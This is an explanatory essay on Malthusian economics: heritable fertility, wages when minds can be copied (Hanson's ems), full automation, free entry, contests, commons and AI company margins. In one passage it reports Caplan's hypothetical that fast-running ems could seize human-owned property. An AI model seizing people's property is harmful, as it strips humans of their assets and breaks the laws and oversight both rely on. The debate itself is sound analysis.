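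The forecast relies on the fact that large families produce a disproportionate share of the next generation. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average is two, but three-quarters of the children grow up in families of three. The average child's family therefore has 2.5 children, 0.5 more than the average woman has. In Collins and Page's model, average fertility rises each generation by this gap multiplied by heritability. They assume a heritability of 0.3 and a distribution of family sizes for which the gap is always one child, so in the model, fertility in countries that have completed the transition rises by 0.3 children per woman every generation.

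With this change to the United Nations' method, projected world fertility at the end of the century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, which puts it above the roughly 2.1 needed for each generation to replace itself. The projected world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and it is still growing.

Other studies compare parents and children directly. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) reports that the correlation between their family sizes ranges from 0.10 to 0.20 in several countries. These correlations account for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in family size, but a heritability of 0.3 would produce a correlation in this range, since a child gets half its genes from each parent. Upbringing also makes children resemble their parents, so heritability may be lower than that.

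Studies disagree about whether the link between people's number of siblings and their number of children is changing. Beaujouan and Solaz cite one study that found it growing stronger among women born in the mid-twentieth century in a few developed countries, and another that found it stable in Sweden between people born in 1940 and 1955. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that people have about 4 per cent more children for each additional sibling. At that rate, someone with four siblings would have about 12 per cent more children than someone with one.

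An effect this small can add up over many generations, but so far other changes have overwhelmed it. Fertility is below replacement in nearly every country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and Kearney and Levine put it at or below one child per woman in South Korea, Singapore and China. According to an analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity is probably now below replacement for the first time. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, reported in March 2026 that more developed countries now tend to have lower fertility, and that births have fallen steeply even in the Nordic countries. Some demographers had expected births to recover in the most developed countries.

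Bostrom's forecast requires a constant environment, and these falls show that the environment has changed. They do not show that heritability is zero, because a drop of half a child in one generation would hide an upward effect of 0.3. One of the two researchers who made the heritability forecast has since accepted, in a reply to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, that it is a fair question whether fertility will rise above replacement again.

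### Groups that grow and groups that leak

Hanson's forecast does not need average fertility to recover soon. A single group that stays above replacement and keeps enough of its children would be sufficient. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, worked out what "enough" means. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in a high-fertility group and p the share of children who keep the group's habits as adults. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

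p × F < 1

Bostrom gives a figure of nine births per Hutterite woman, from a 1953 study. If all the children survived and half were girls, F would be 4.5, and the group would grow as long as it kept more than 22 per cent of them. With three children per woman it would have to keep more than 67 per cent, and with 2.4 children, more than 83 per cent. A fall in fertility therefore makes a group's growth much more vulnerable to the loss of members.

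People can also join a high-fertility group. In one of Arenberg and colleagues' examples, women in the group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. The group keeps 80 per cent of the children born into it, and a quarter of the children born outside it join. In the long run about three-quarters of the population belongs to the group, but the total population still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation. If the group kept 85 per cent of its children, the population would grow by nearly 4 per cent a generation.

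Arenberg and colleagues show that a steady flow of people from one existing way of life to another is enough to keep fertility low. This weakens a common argument that low fertility must be temporary. A model by Kolk and colleagues, described in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, had implied that low fertility could last only if people kept inventing new ways of life that favour small families.

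They also found that fertility is falling within high-fertility populations. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. In all but two, later generations had fewer children by age 30. When they divided India into 16 groups by region, religion, education and type of settlement, fertility had fallen in every one. In the United States, women who attend religious services still have more children than those who do not, but in both groups, those born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

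But these are broad categories with weak boundaries. The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim are much smaller and more separate, so a trend among religious Americans in general might not apply to them. Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa reach a conclusion closer to Hanson's in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026). In their model, parents try to pass on their culture and choose how many children to have. When they fitted the model to American and world data, groups with high fertility and high retention made up a growing share of the population until the total began to grow again. The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about how well such groups keep their children and their habits.

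### Restricting reproduction

Even if such a group exists, those in charge might limit its growth. One reader of Hanson's essay expected this, and thought reproduction would stay unrestricted mainly where few people wanted large families.

Limits on reproduction could prevent a general return to subsistence only if rulers imposed them while they still had the power to do so. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a country and multiplies by 2.4 each generation while everyone else only replaces themselves. The group becomes the majority in the sixth generation, and in a democracy it could then repeal the limits. Regions with limits would also have to keep out migrants from regions without them and defend themselves against faster-growing rivals.

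Milder measures might not be enough. Bostrom notes that welfare programmes now ensure that children survive even when their parents cannot support them. A government could withdraw that help, but this would slow reproduction only in the families that rely on it, and only by bringing back the poverty the policy was meant to prevent.

Hanson expects universal coordination to be far harder in the distant future, when people have spread across space and differ much more from one another. He thinks a few choices about coordination made now, in what he calls the dreamtime, could permanently change the options open to later generations. If he is right, a limit on reproduction would be easiest to agree on now, even though falling birth rates make it seem least necessary.

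## Wages when minds can be copied

Falling birth rates protect incomes only while having children is the only way to add workers. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described another way, in which engineers would scan a human brain, record the state of every small unit, such as a cell or a synapse, and model all the units together on a computer. They would have to know how each unit behaves but not how the whole brain thinks, just as programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without understanding how the software works. If the model were good enough, this "upload" would respond to what it saw and heard as the original person would, so it could do that person's job. A copy of it could start work at once, with no childhood or schooling.

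Hanson assumed that engineers would scan human brains into software before anyone could write software as intelligent as a person. In a later io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he estimated that AI would take two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. AI has advanced far faster than that. But his argument about wages needs only a capable worker that exists as software, whether engineers scanned it or trained it.

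### Copying on credit

Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law and does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that level, she agrees even if the copy must repay a loan for its own computer.

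An upload's copies reason as she does, so copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest income they accept. Suppose contract lawyers earn $60 an hour. Most uploads refuse to make copies that would earn less than $40, but a handful would accept $5. The handful keep copying until pay is close to $5, and everyone else must accept that wage or leave. More lawyers are working than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and copies of a few minds make up a large part of the profession.

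Uploads could also enter trades in which none of them has experience. If the wage would cover the cost of learning the trade as well as the cost of living, investors could lend a copy the money to train. Hanson expected some delays, because people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and creative work would suffer if all the staff thought alike. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

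Wages might stop falling once no capable upload thought another copy worth making. Otherwise they would fall to subsistence, the level at which any further cut would reduce workers' productivity so much that they could not afford even the lower standard of living. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads willing to work for little, which would eventually bring wages close to subsistence.

### The price of a copied worker

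In the io9 interview, Hanson gave a more exact rule. He now called uploads "ems", short for emulations. The hourly wage w for a type of job is

w = h + T/(N·t) + e

Here h is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the job, N is the number of copies of the trained em, and t is the number of hours each copy works. The extra payoff needed to get a second productive em to compete for the job is e.

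Suppose the hardware costs $2 an hour and training costs $1 million. If 10,000 copies work 5,000 hours each, training adds two cents an hour, so the wage is about $2.02, while a human in the same job earns $60. A single copy would have to charge $202 an hour to recover its training cost. Four copies could each charge $52 and undercut the human, and a hundred could each charge $4.

The extra payoff matters because the owner of the only trained em could charge just under $60. A second investor will train a rival only if they expect to recover another $1 million from sales. If the two investors split the market evenly, each spreads the training cost over 5,000 copies, and the wage is $2.04. The extra cents repay whoever paid for the training, so they are not a surplus for the worker.

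When hardware costs $2 an hour, an em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen costs $6 for each hour worked, because it needs hardware all day. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs only $2 per hour worked. Hanson thinks this saving is large enough that most em workers would be such short-lived copies, although employers might retire them to a slow, cheap life of leisure instead of ending them.

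### Whether uploads could keep wages up

Hanson developed the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016). In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, *The Age of Em* states two assumptions behind its low wages: enough ems agree to copy themselves, and ems have not organized to avoid competing with each other.

Reluctance to be copied is a weak barrier, because copies of a few willing minds can fill a whole trade. Hanson thinks some ems would let anyone copy them for any task. Thieves who stole a single copy of an unwilling em could make millions more. Caplan argued on Econlib in July 2016 that humans, not ems, would decide which brains to copy. Unless law or morality stopped them, he thought, self-interest would lead them to pick docile people and treat the copies as slaves.

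Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves. Slavery also pays little when wages are near subsistence, since an owner can take only what the worker produces beyond the cost of upkeep. But wages fall whether or not that claim is right, because rapid population growth pushes pay down however docile the workers are, as Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*.

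*The Age of Em* predicts that copying would remove most of the wage premium for scarce talent. Today a brilliant lawyer earns more than an average one because few lawyers are brilliant, but with copying, the best mind could be as plentiful as any other. Pay would still vary with the cost of training. Wage inequality would fall, though wealth inequality might not, and firms would hire more lawyers relative to janitors because the gap between their wages would be smaller.

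A family of copies could keep a premium as long as nobody else did the job as well. If its members finish in one hour what the next-best em does in two, they can charge nearly $4.04 an hour while the rival charges $2.02. About half their pay is a rent on the family's skill, and that rent lasts until someone trains an equally good competitor.

Families might also try to raise their pay by limiting their own numbers, and Hanson expected some to centralize decisions about copying for this reason. Suppose one family sells legal work at $20 an hour. A rival that charged slightly less would earn almost $18 an hour after paying $2 for hardware, so twelve copies working 5,000 hours each would repay the $1 million cost of training. The first family could try to deter the rival by threatening to cut its price to $2 once the rival had paid for training. But customers who need 50 million hours of work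 would save about $900 million at that price, so they have good reason to pay for the rival's training. Limiting numbers works only if nearly every family able to learn the trade takes part.

A government could instead set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson accepts that this would raise pay, but he expects places with such laws to lose ground to places without them. Some businesspeople would evade the law by running hidden copies of themselves. If the minimum in the example were $15, each hidden copy would save about $13 an hour, or $65,000 over its working life. Hanson thinks stopping this might require draconian enforcement. He assumes little regulation partly because such a world is easier to analyse, so his forecast does not show that regulation would be weak.

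### Can technology outrun copying?

In the Malthusian model, income per head keeps rising only if technology improves faster than a·m, where a is the fixed factor's share of output and m is the maximum rate of population growth. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 per cent. With that share, and human population growing at Malthus's maximum of 2.8 per cent a year, technology would have to improve faster than only 0.14 per cent a year.

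Hanson thinks an em economy could double every month. If the number of copies can double that fast, m is 12 × ln2, or about 8.3 a year. With a natural-resource share of 5 per cent, technology would have to improve at a continuous rate of about 42 per cent a year, or 52 per cent over twelve months, to stop income per copy from falling. The requirement would rise if land and energy became scarcer. Trammell and Patel presume that the natural-resource share would approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories filled the world, though they think it may stay low for a long time. At a share of 20 per cent, technology would have to improve more than fivefold every year.

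Caplan finds it far-fetched that the economy could double every month. He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or good locations. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that people could have said the same before farming and industry sped up growth, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Those precedents show that growth can speed up a great deal, but not that the economy can double every month.

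The conclusion would hold even if copies doubled yearly rather than monthly, since technology would still have to improve by about 3.5 per cent a year. The first few doublings might not need new factories. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that once developers can create one digital mind, they will probably have enough computing power to run many.

### Machines that first raise wages and then lower them

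So far, machines have mostly made human workers more valuable. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in which this continues for a long time and then reverses. Output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

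At first, intelligent machines cost too much for anyone to build. Ordinary computers do work that complements what people do, and wages rise with output per person. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually an investor can earn as much from a machine worker as from any other computer. From then on, investors build machine workers until

wage = P × (I + d)

Here P is the price of the hardware, I is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. The right-hand side is the cost of owning the hardware for a year, which is the interest on its price plus the value it loses. The model holds interest rates constant, so wages fall as fast as hardware prices.

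In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year. The economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines replace people and by 45 per cent afterwards, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The number of machine workers grows faster than the economy, at about 80 per cent a year, so output per worker falls. At that pace, a wage of $60 would fall to $2 in just under ten years.

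This fall in wages is much worse for people than for machines. A machine's hardware cost falls as fast as its wage, so the wage always covers it, but the prices of human food and housing do not halve every two years.

The result still holds when Hanson lets computers take over one type of job at a time, but it changes if customers insist on human service. When labour that only humans can do keeps an exponent of 0.05 in the output equation, human wages rise along with output per person, and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

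### Human wages under full automation

In a later newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) gives two reasons why human wages might fall if machines could do every job. In the short run, developers might add AI workers much faster than anyone could build the factories, roads and railways that make workers productive. In the long run, land and energy would run short, and technology could not improve forever to make up for the shortage.

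In a Malthusian economy, wages cannot stay below human subsistence for long, but AI workers would remove this floor. Wages could then fall to the cost of the energy AI workers need, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. These odds are a judgement, since the model does not include dates.

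Scarce land alone would take a long time to produce such a fall. Suppose land earns 5 per cent of output, and the workforce and all its equipment double while land and technology stay the same. Each such doubling lowers wages by only 3.4 per cent. Cutting them from $60 to $2 would take 98 doublings, which would multiply the workforce by more than 10^29. For wages to fall that far sooner, land's share of output would have to rise far above its present level, or some other input would have to run short.

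Barnett also answers a common argument from comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing and trading even with partners who are better at everything. The principle implies that people could still find useful work, but not that the work would pay enough to buy the food they need.

The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, works out which assumptions make wages fall. Much depends on returns to scale, which are constant if doubling the number of workers and machines would double output. Returns are decreasing if land is scarce, and increasing if a larger economy allows more specialization. The table gives the effect on human wages when machines become plentiful.

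| Returns to scale | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people | Machines are perfect substitutes for people |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

With constant returns to scale and robots that are perfect substitutes for human workers, wages depend on the price of a robot. Suppose equipment earns a third of output and each worker now uses $100,000 of it. In Trammell's model, firms divide their capital between robots and equipment until both earn the same return, which leaves every worker, human or robot, with equipment worth half the price of a robot. Wages stay where they were if a robot costs $200,000, double if it costs $1.6 million, and halve if it costs $25,000.

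In Hanson's model, wages halve when the price of a robot falls from $200,000 to $25,000. They would fall to an eighth if the return on capital stayed the same, but it quadruples, so renting a robot costs half as much as before. The $2.02 wage also depends on rental prices. Hardware that can do $60 of work rents for $2 only once manufacturers have built so much of it that nobody will pay more.

The table assumes that all capital is alike. Trammell shows that wages can fall toward zero even with constant returns and imperfect substitutes if capital that works alone improves faster than capital that helps people work. Investors then move their money into automated production, and people keep only the most necessary tools. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for now because so little of world income goes to natural resources. Barnett replied that the two of them identify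 almost the same conditions for low wages, and called those conditions fairly plausible.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that workers would eventually earn at most the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce their work. Labour's share of income would fall to zero as computing power grew, but total wages would not fall below their level before automation. To prove that wages have this floor, Restrepo imagines 1 per cent of workers, with a representative mix of skills, leaving to set up an economy without AI. Under constant returns, they would produce 1 per cent of what the whole economy produced before automation. A competitive economy uses workers where they add most to output, so their work in the economy with AI must be worth at least that much.

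Such a colony would need somewhere to live and grow food. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if people and machines compete for land or other scarce resources. Even then, the sum of wages and rents would not fall, but this would help only landowners. Some workers can also lose while the total rises. Where computing power is the bottleneck, wages adjust gradually. Where the bottleneck is knowing how to automate a job, workers earn a premium for tasks that machines still cannot do, and they lose it suddenly once machines can do the last of those tasks.

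When AI lowers some workers' wages, other workers' wages can rise. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with one group of workers that AI can replace and two that it cannot. During the transition, the wage of the replaceable group equals the price of the AI that does the same work. Competition keeps the cost of producing a unit of output equal to its price, so cheaper AI must raise other wages. If replaceable work makes up half of costs and AI halves the price of that work, the wages of the other two groups double on average.

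*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that workers' savings fund part of automation, so automation that cuts wages too early can weaken its own funding. This constraint disappears at what the paper calls breakaway, when savings from machine and AI income are enough to pay for further automation. Adding more AI workers lowers total human labour income if they are close substitutes for people and raises it if they are not. Even when that total shrinks, average pay in the remaining human jobs can rise.

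### Living off capital

People whose wages collapse can still be rich if they own assets. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to prepare for uploads by investing in mutual funds, real estate and other assets, so that less of their wealth would be at risk if wages fell steeply. If output grows by 45 per cent a year, as in Hanson's model, people who keep a constant share of all capital see their income from it grow at the same rate. Someone with $10,000 a year from investments would make up the loss of a $60,000 salary in about four years, while someone with no investments would never make it up.

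Caplan first objected on Econlib in 2009 to Hanson's forecast of falling incomes. He argued that economic value need not come from matter, so growth could continue forever in virtual worlds. Readers replied that simulations run on computers, and that the computing power used to improve a virtual world could run more minds instead.

By 2011, again on Econlib, Caplan reported near-complete agreement with Hanson, which he summed up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon had argued that growing populations make people richer. In Caplan's version, wages fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans also own the land, the capital and the robots. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objected that this meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx had predicted.

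Many people own very little capital. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent hold no shares. For the poorer half, housing makes up about half of their wealth, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to automated production.

Owners who save the most would pull ahead of the others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a quarter of its earnings. After 50 years both are more than a thousand times richer, but the first has over eight times as much as the second. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, the world would eventually belong to the richest and most patient investors and their heirs, whatever their birth rates. One reader thought even this was too optimistic for humans, because AI systems would recognize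 before people did which new kinds of capital were worth owning.

Owners also need their property rights to last. Hanson hoped that humans could be the retirees of the em world, and that ems would hesitate to rob them if both relied on the same laws and financial system. Caplan answered on Econlib in June 2016 that fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be around 40 per cent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations with the same independent risk, so stable institutions would lower it and a steady loss of human influence would raise it. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would follow the year or two the em era might last.

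In 1994, Hanson advised keeping the peace by letting uploads live, work and trade under the same institutions as everyone else, and he warned against taxing them especially heavily. This advice limits another of his suggestions, that governments tax uploads and their copies to compensate people who lose their wages. If income is measured per copy, such a tax would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich.

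## Where profits go when firms compete

Hanson's em lawyers lose their high pay because a second investor can train a rival. Ordinary firms face the same threat. Economists call it *free entry*, meaning that anyone who can pay the usual costs may start a business in the industry.

Suppose a bakery costs $200,000 to open, and investors could earn 8 per cent a year on that money in another business of similar risk. This 8 per cent is the *cost of capital*, and here it comes to $16,000 a year. If existing bakeries earn $50,000 a year, somebody will open another one. Newcomers take customers from the older bakeries and push down the price of bread, and they keep arriving until a bakery earns about $16,000. That accounting profit is just enough to keep the owners' money in the business, so it is the firm's version of subsistence.

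Money for this kind of entry can come from other industries, so the extra profit can vanish within a few years even if the population is constant. The scarce factor is the amount customers are willing to spend on bread.

### What customers gain

Antoine Augustin Cournot published a simple model of this process in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the highest price anyone would pay exceeds the cost of making a unit by 1, and each extra unit of output lowers the price by 1. If a firm's rivals produce R in total, its profit from producing q is q(1 − q − R), which is largest when q = (1 − R)/2. With n identical firms, each therefore produces 1/(n + 1), and the price exceeds the unit cost by the same amount.

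The table shows who gets the surplus. Customers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they pay.

| Number of firms | Profit of all firms together | Gain to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.413 | 0.496 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.500 |

When a market goes from one firm to ten, total profit falls by two-thirds, and each firm earns 97 per cent less than the single firm did. Customers gain more than the firms lose, because lower prices also let them buy more.

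The table leaves out the cost of entry. Suppose each firm must also spend 0.01 on a factory, however much it produces. Firms then enter until there are nine, when each earns just enough to pay for its factory. Customers get 0.405 and the firms keep nothing. With only four firms, customers would get 0.32 and the firms would keep 0.12 after paying for their factories, for a total of 0.44. The last five entrants mostly take sales from the first four, so part of the lost profit pays for duplicate factories instead of reaching customers. The total with nine firms is still higher than the 0.365 that a single firm would yield.

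### Contests

Rivals sometimes compete for a prize of fixed size, such as a government licence, and what they spend on winning it may benefit nobody else. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled this in 1980 as a kind of lottery. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, and the losers get nothing back. If the prize is worth v and the others spend R in total, a contestant who spends x expects to gain

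v·x/(x + R) − x

Spending another dollar is worthwhile as long as it raises the expected prize by more than a dollar. When all n contestants reason this way about a prize worth v, each spends v(n − 1)/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Two rivals spend half of it and ten spend 90 per cent. For a prize of $100, each of ten rivals spends $9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning, and expects to gain $1. If they had all spent nothing and drawn lots, each would have expected to gain $10.

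People in laboratory experiments usually spend even more than theory predicts. In the first such experiment, in 1989, pairs of players competed for $8. Theory predicted that each would spend $2, but the average was significantly higher. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28, with a median excess of 72 per cent over the theoretical amount. In one experiment, the excess was 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine, so the groups spent about 65, 121 and 293 per cent of the value of the prize.

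Some of this overspending comes from a wish to win. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40 per cent of the players paid to compete for a prize of zero. Players also overspend by mistake, and their mistakes are larger when they have more money to spend. In theory, four players competing for a prize of 120 should each spend 22.5. They spent 29.3 on average when they started with 60, and 21.0 when they started with 40. The two studies that found no significant overspending both gave players little money compared with the prize.

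Because of this dependence on starting money, the laboratory figures may not apply to firms. The experimenter supplies the players' money, whereas a firm that repeatedly spends more than it can win eventually runs out of money. But a firm with large reserves or eager investors could overspend for years. Unequal rivals also waste less. Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reports that weaker players cut back against a stronger one, which lowers total spending.

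The share of spending that is wasted depends on what the contestants buy. Lobbying for a licence produces little of lasting value, but research in a patent race can produce knowledge that others use. If rivals compete by giving up something they all value, such as safety, the contest becomes a race to the bottom.

### Resources that nobody owns

Open access to a natural resource can use up a surplus even when firms are not competing for a single prize. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argues that overfishing is a symptom of the more basic fact that the sea yields no rent. Nobody can charge for access to an open fishing ground the way a farmer who owns good land can charge for its use. *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation* (Copes, 1972) states that any rent that reaches the marginal operator attracts more labour and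 capital.

Suppose E boats work a fishing ground, each catches 100 − E tonnes a year, and running a boat for a year costs the price of 20 tonnes. A single owner of the ground would make the most profit with 40 boats. They would catch 2,400 tonnes, of which 800 would pay for the boats and 1,600 would be surplus. Without an owner, more people would buy boats, because each of those 40 catches 40 tonnes more than it needs to cover its costs. They would stop at 80 boats, when each catches 20 tonnes and only covers its costs. The total catch would then be 1,600 tonnes, a third less than with 40 boats.

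In the Cournot market, customers received most of what the firms lost. In the fishery, customers get fewer fish, and the surplus goes into boats and labour that could have produced something else. Gordon's argument led fishery managers to create tradable quotas, which are saleable rights to part of the catch, according to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*.

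Profits disappear completely only if everyone who fishes is equally good at it. When other skippers break even, one who can run a boat for the price of 15 tonnes of fish still makes a profit worth 5 tonnes. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* notes that early models assumed identical users but that, according to later theory and observation, better-placed users keep some rent. Competition removes these gains only if others can copy the skill or take over the better position.

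*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies similar reasoning to space. In its model, colonists travel in "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, use the resources there to grow, and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because he doubts anyone could enforce claims to empty places against travellers moving near the speed of light. He also assumes that the first wave has been spreading long enough for selection to determine how the colonists at its front behave.

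Suppose each colony at the front launches a thousand seeds and two survive to found new colonies. Some colonies could then launch earlier, with only 500 seeds, and still have one survivor on average. Their descendants would gain a little time in every generation and reach the next oases first. The front is stable only when no lineage can launch earlier and still replace itself, which means that exactly one seed from each colony survives on average. Colonists therefore use as much of an oasis as they can to replace themselves a little farther out, however rich the oasis is.

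Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes kindling and leaves thick trunks standing. Colonists use up the resources that support rapid growth and leave those that support growth too slow to help them keep up. Those who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilizations. Much of the matter in a colonized region could therefore remain unused. Hanson suggests this may be why astronomers see so many untouched stars, even if colonists once passed by.

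Slower colonists with other values could also use the unused matter, and Hanson calls leaving them out perhaps the most serious omission from his model. He also left out property rights among colonies and other forms of coordination. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the assumption that selection has enough time to work. The short hops in Hanson's model require many generations of colonies. If settlers could launch directly to very distant galaxies, there would be few generations, and each launch would use only limited resources.

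### Do markets select profitable firms?

Hanson's colonists need not understand the process that selects them. The economist Armen Alchian made the same point about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Managers cannot reliably maximize profit, because they do not know how their decisions will turn out. But unprofitable firms disappear and profitable ones survive, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, though none of them planned the route.

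Economists have often assumed that firms maximize profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) examines whether market selection justifies this assumption, starting with Alchian's argument. Alchian's own claim was weaker. A firm needs a positive profit to survive, and for that it only has to be better than its actual competitors. For example, all the bakers in a town could take Fridays off and stay in business until someone opened a bakery that worked Fridays too.

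Long survival does not prove good management either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone.

Studies of real firms suggest that selection favours the more productive ones but leaves large differences in productivity and profit. In a 2011 survey of research on productivity, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive plants are more likely to close, as Alchian would expect. But a plant typically keeps between 60 and 80 per cent of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the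 next, so many weak plants last for years. Among several hundred large American manufacturers that Dennis Mueller followed from 1950 to 1972, those with high profits at the start still tended to have above-average profits at the end.

Part of the gap comes from management. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave some Indian textile plants free advice on practices such as quality control and stock-keeping, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The owners had missed out on these gains for years. Tariffs protected them from foreign rivals, and better-run firms grew slowly because families were reluctant to trust outside managers. In the United States, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Protected managers paid their workers more and opened and closed fewer plants, while productivity fell. Both results fit the view that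 slack survives where something shields firms from rivals, but neither suggests that ordinary competition removes it quickly.

Selection can also reduce competition. A company's markup is the amount by which its price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Much of the rise occurred because companies that already had high markups gained market share. Other economists find a much smaller increase when they count more marketing and management spending as a cost of production. If the larger estimate is right, free entry was too weak in much of the economy to compete profits away over several decades.

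### AI companies

Companies selling access to AI models are a useful current case because rivals enter quickly and prices are public. Epoch AI found that the price of matching the score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a separate study in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold on another.

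Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* interprets falling prices as a sign of both stronger competition and greater efficiency. Prices alone cannot show how much each contributed, because a company whose costs fall by a factor of 40 can cut its price by the same factor and keep the same percentage margin.

The newest models have not become steadily cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but followed no clear trend for flagship models. Many flagship models reason at length before they answer, and reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. This fits a market in which a company can charge a premium for an ability until its rivals have it too. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes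 the Claude models, gets more than 80 per cent of its revenue from models no more than six months old. The premium on any one model may therefore be brief, though customers would also move to newer models if Anthropic had no rivals and kept improving its own.

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale give a rare view of margins. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

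Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Matching donations looks more like slack than a cost that rivals forced on the company, although it may help attract staff. The short-term contracts are closer to the millers bidding for a river site, because when many companies want scarce computing capacity at once, its owners can collect part of the surplus. If the capacity had been 12 per cent cheaper, that saving alone would have removed the loss.

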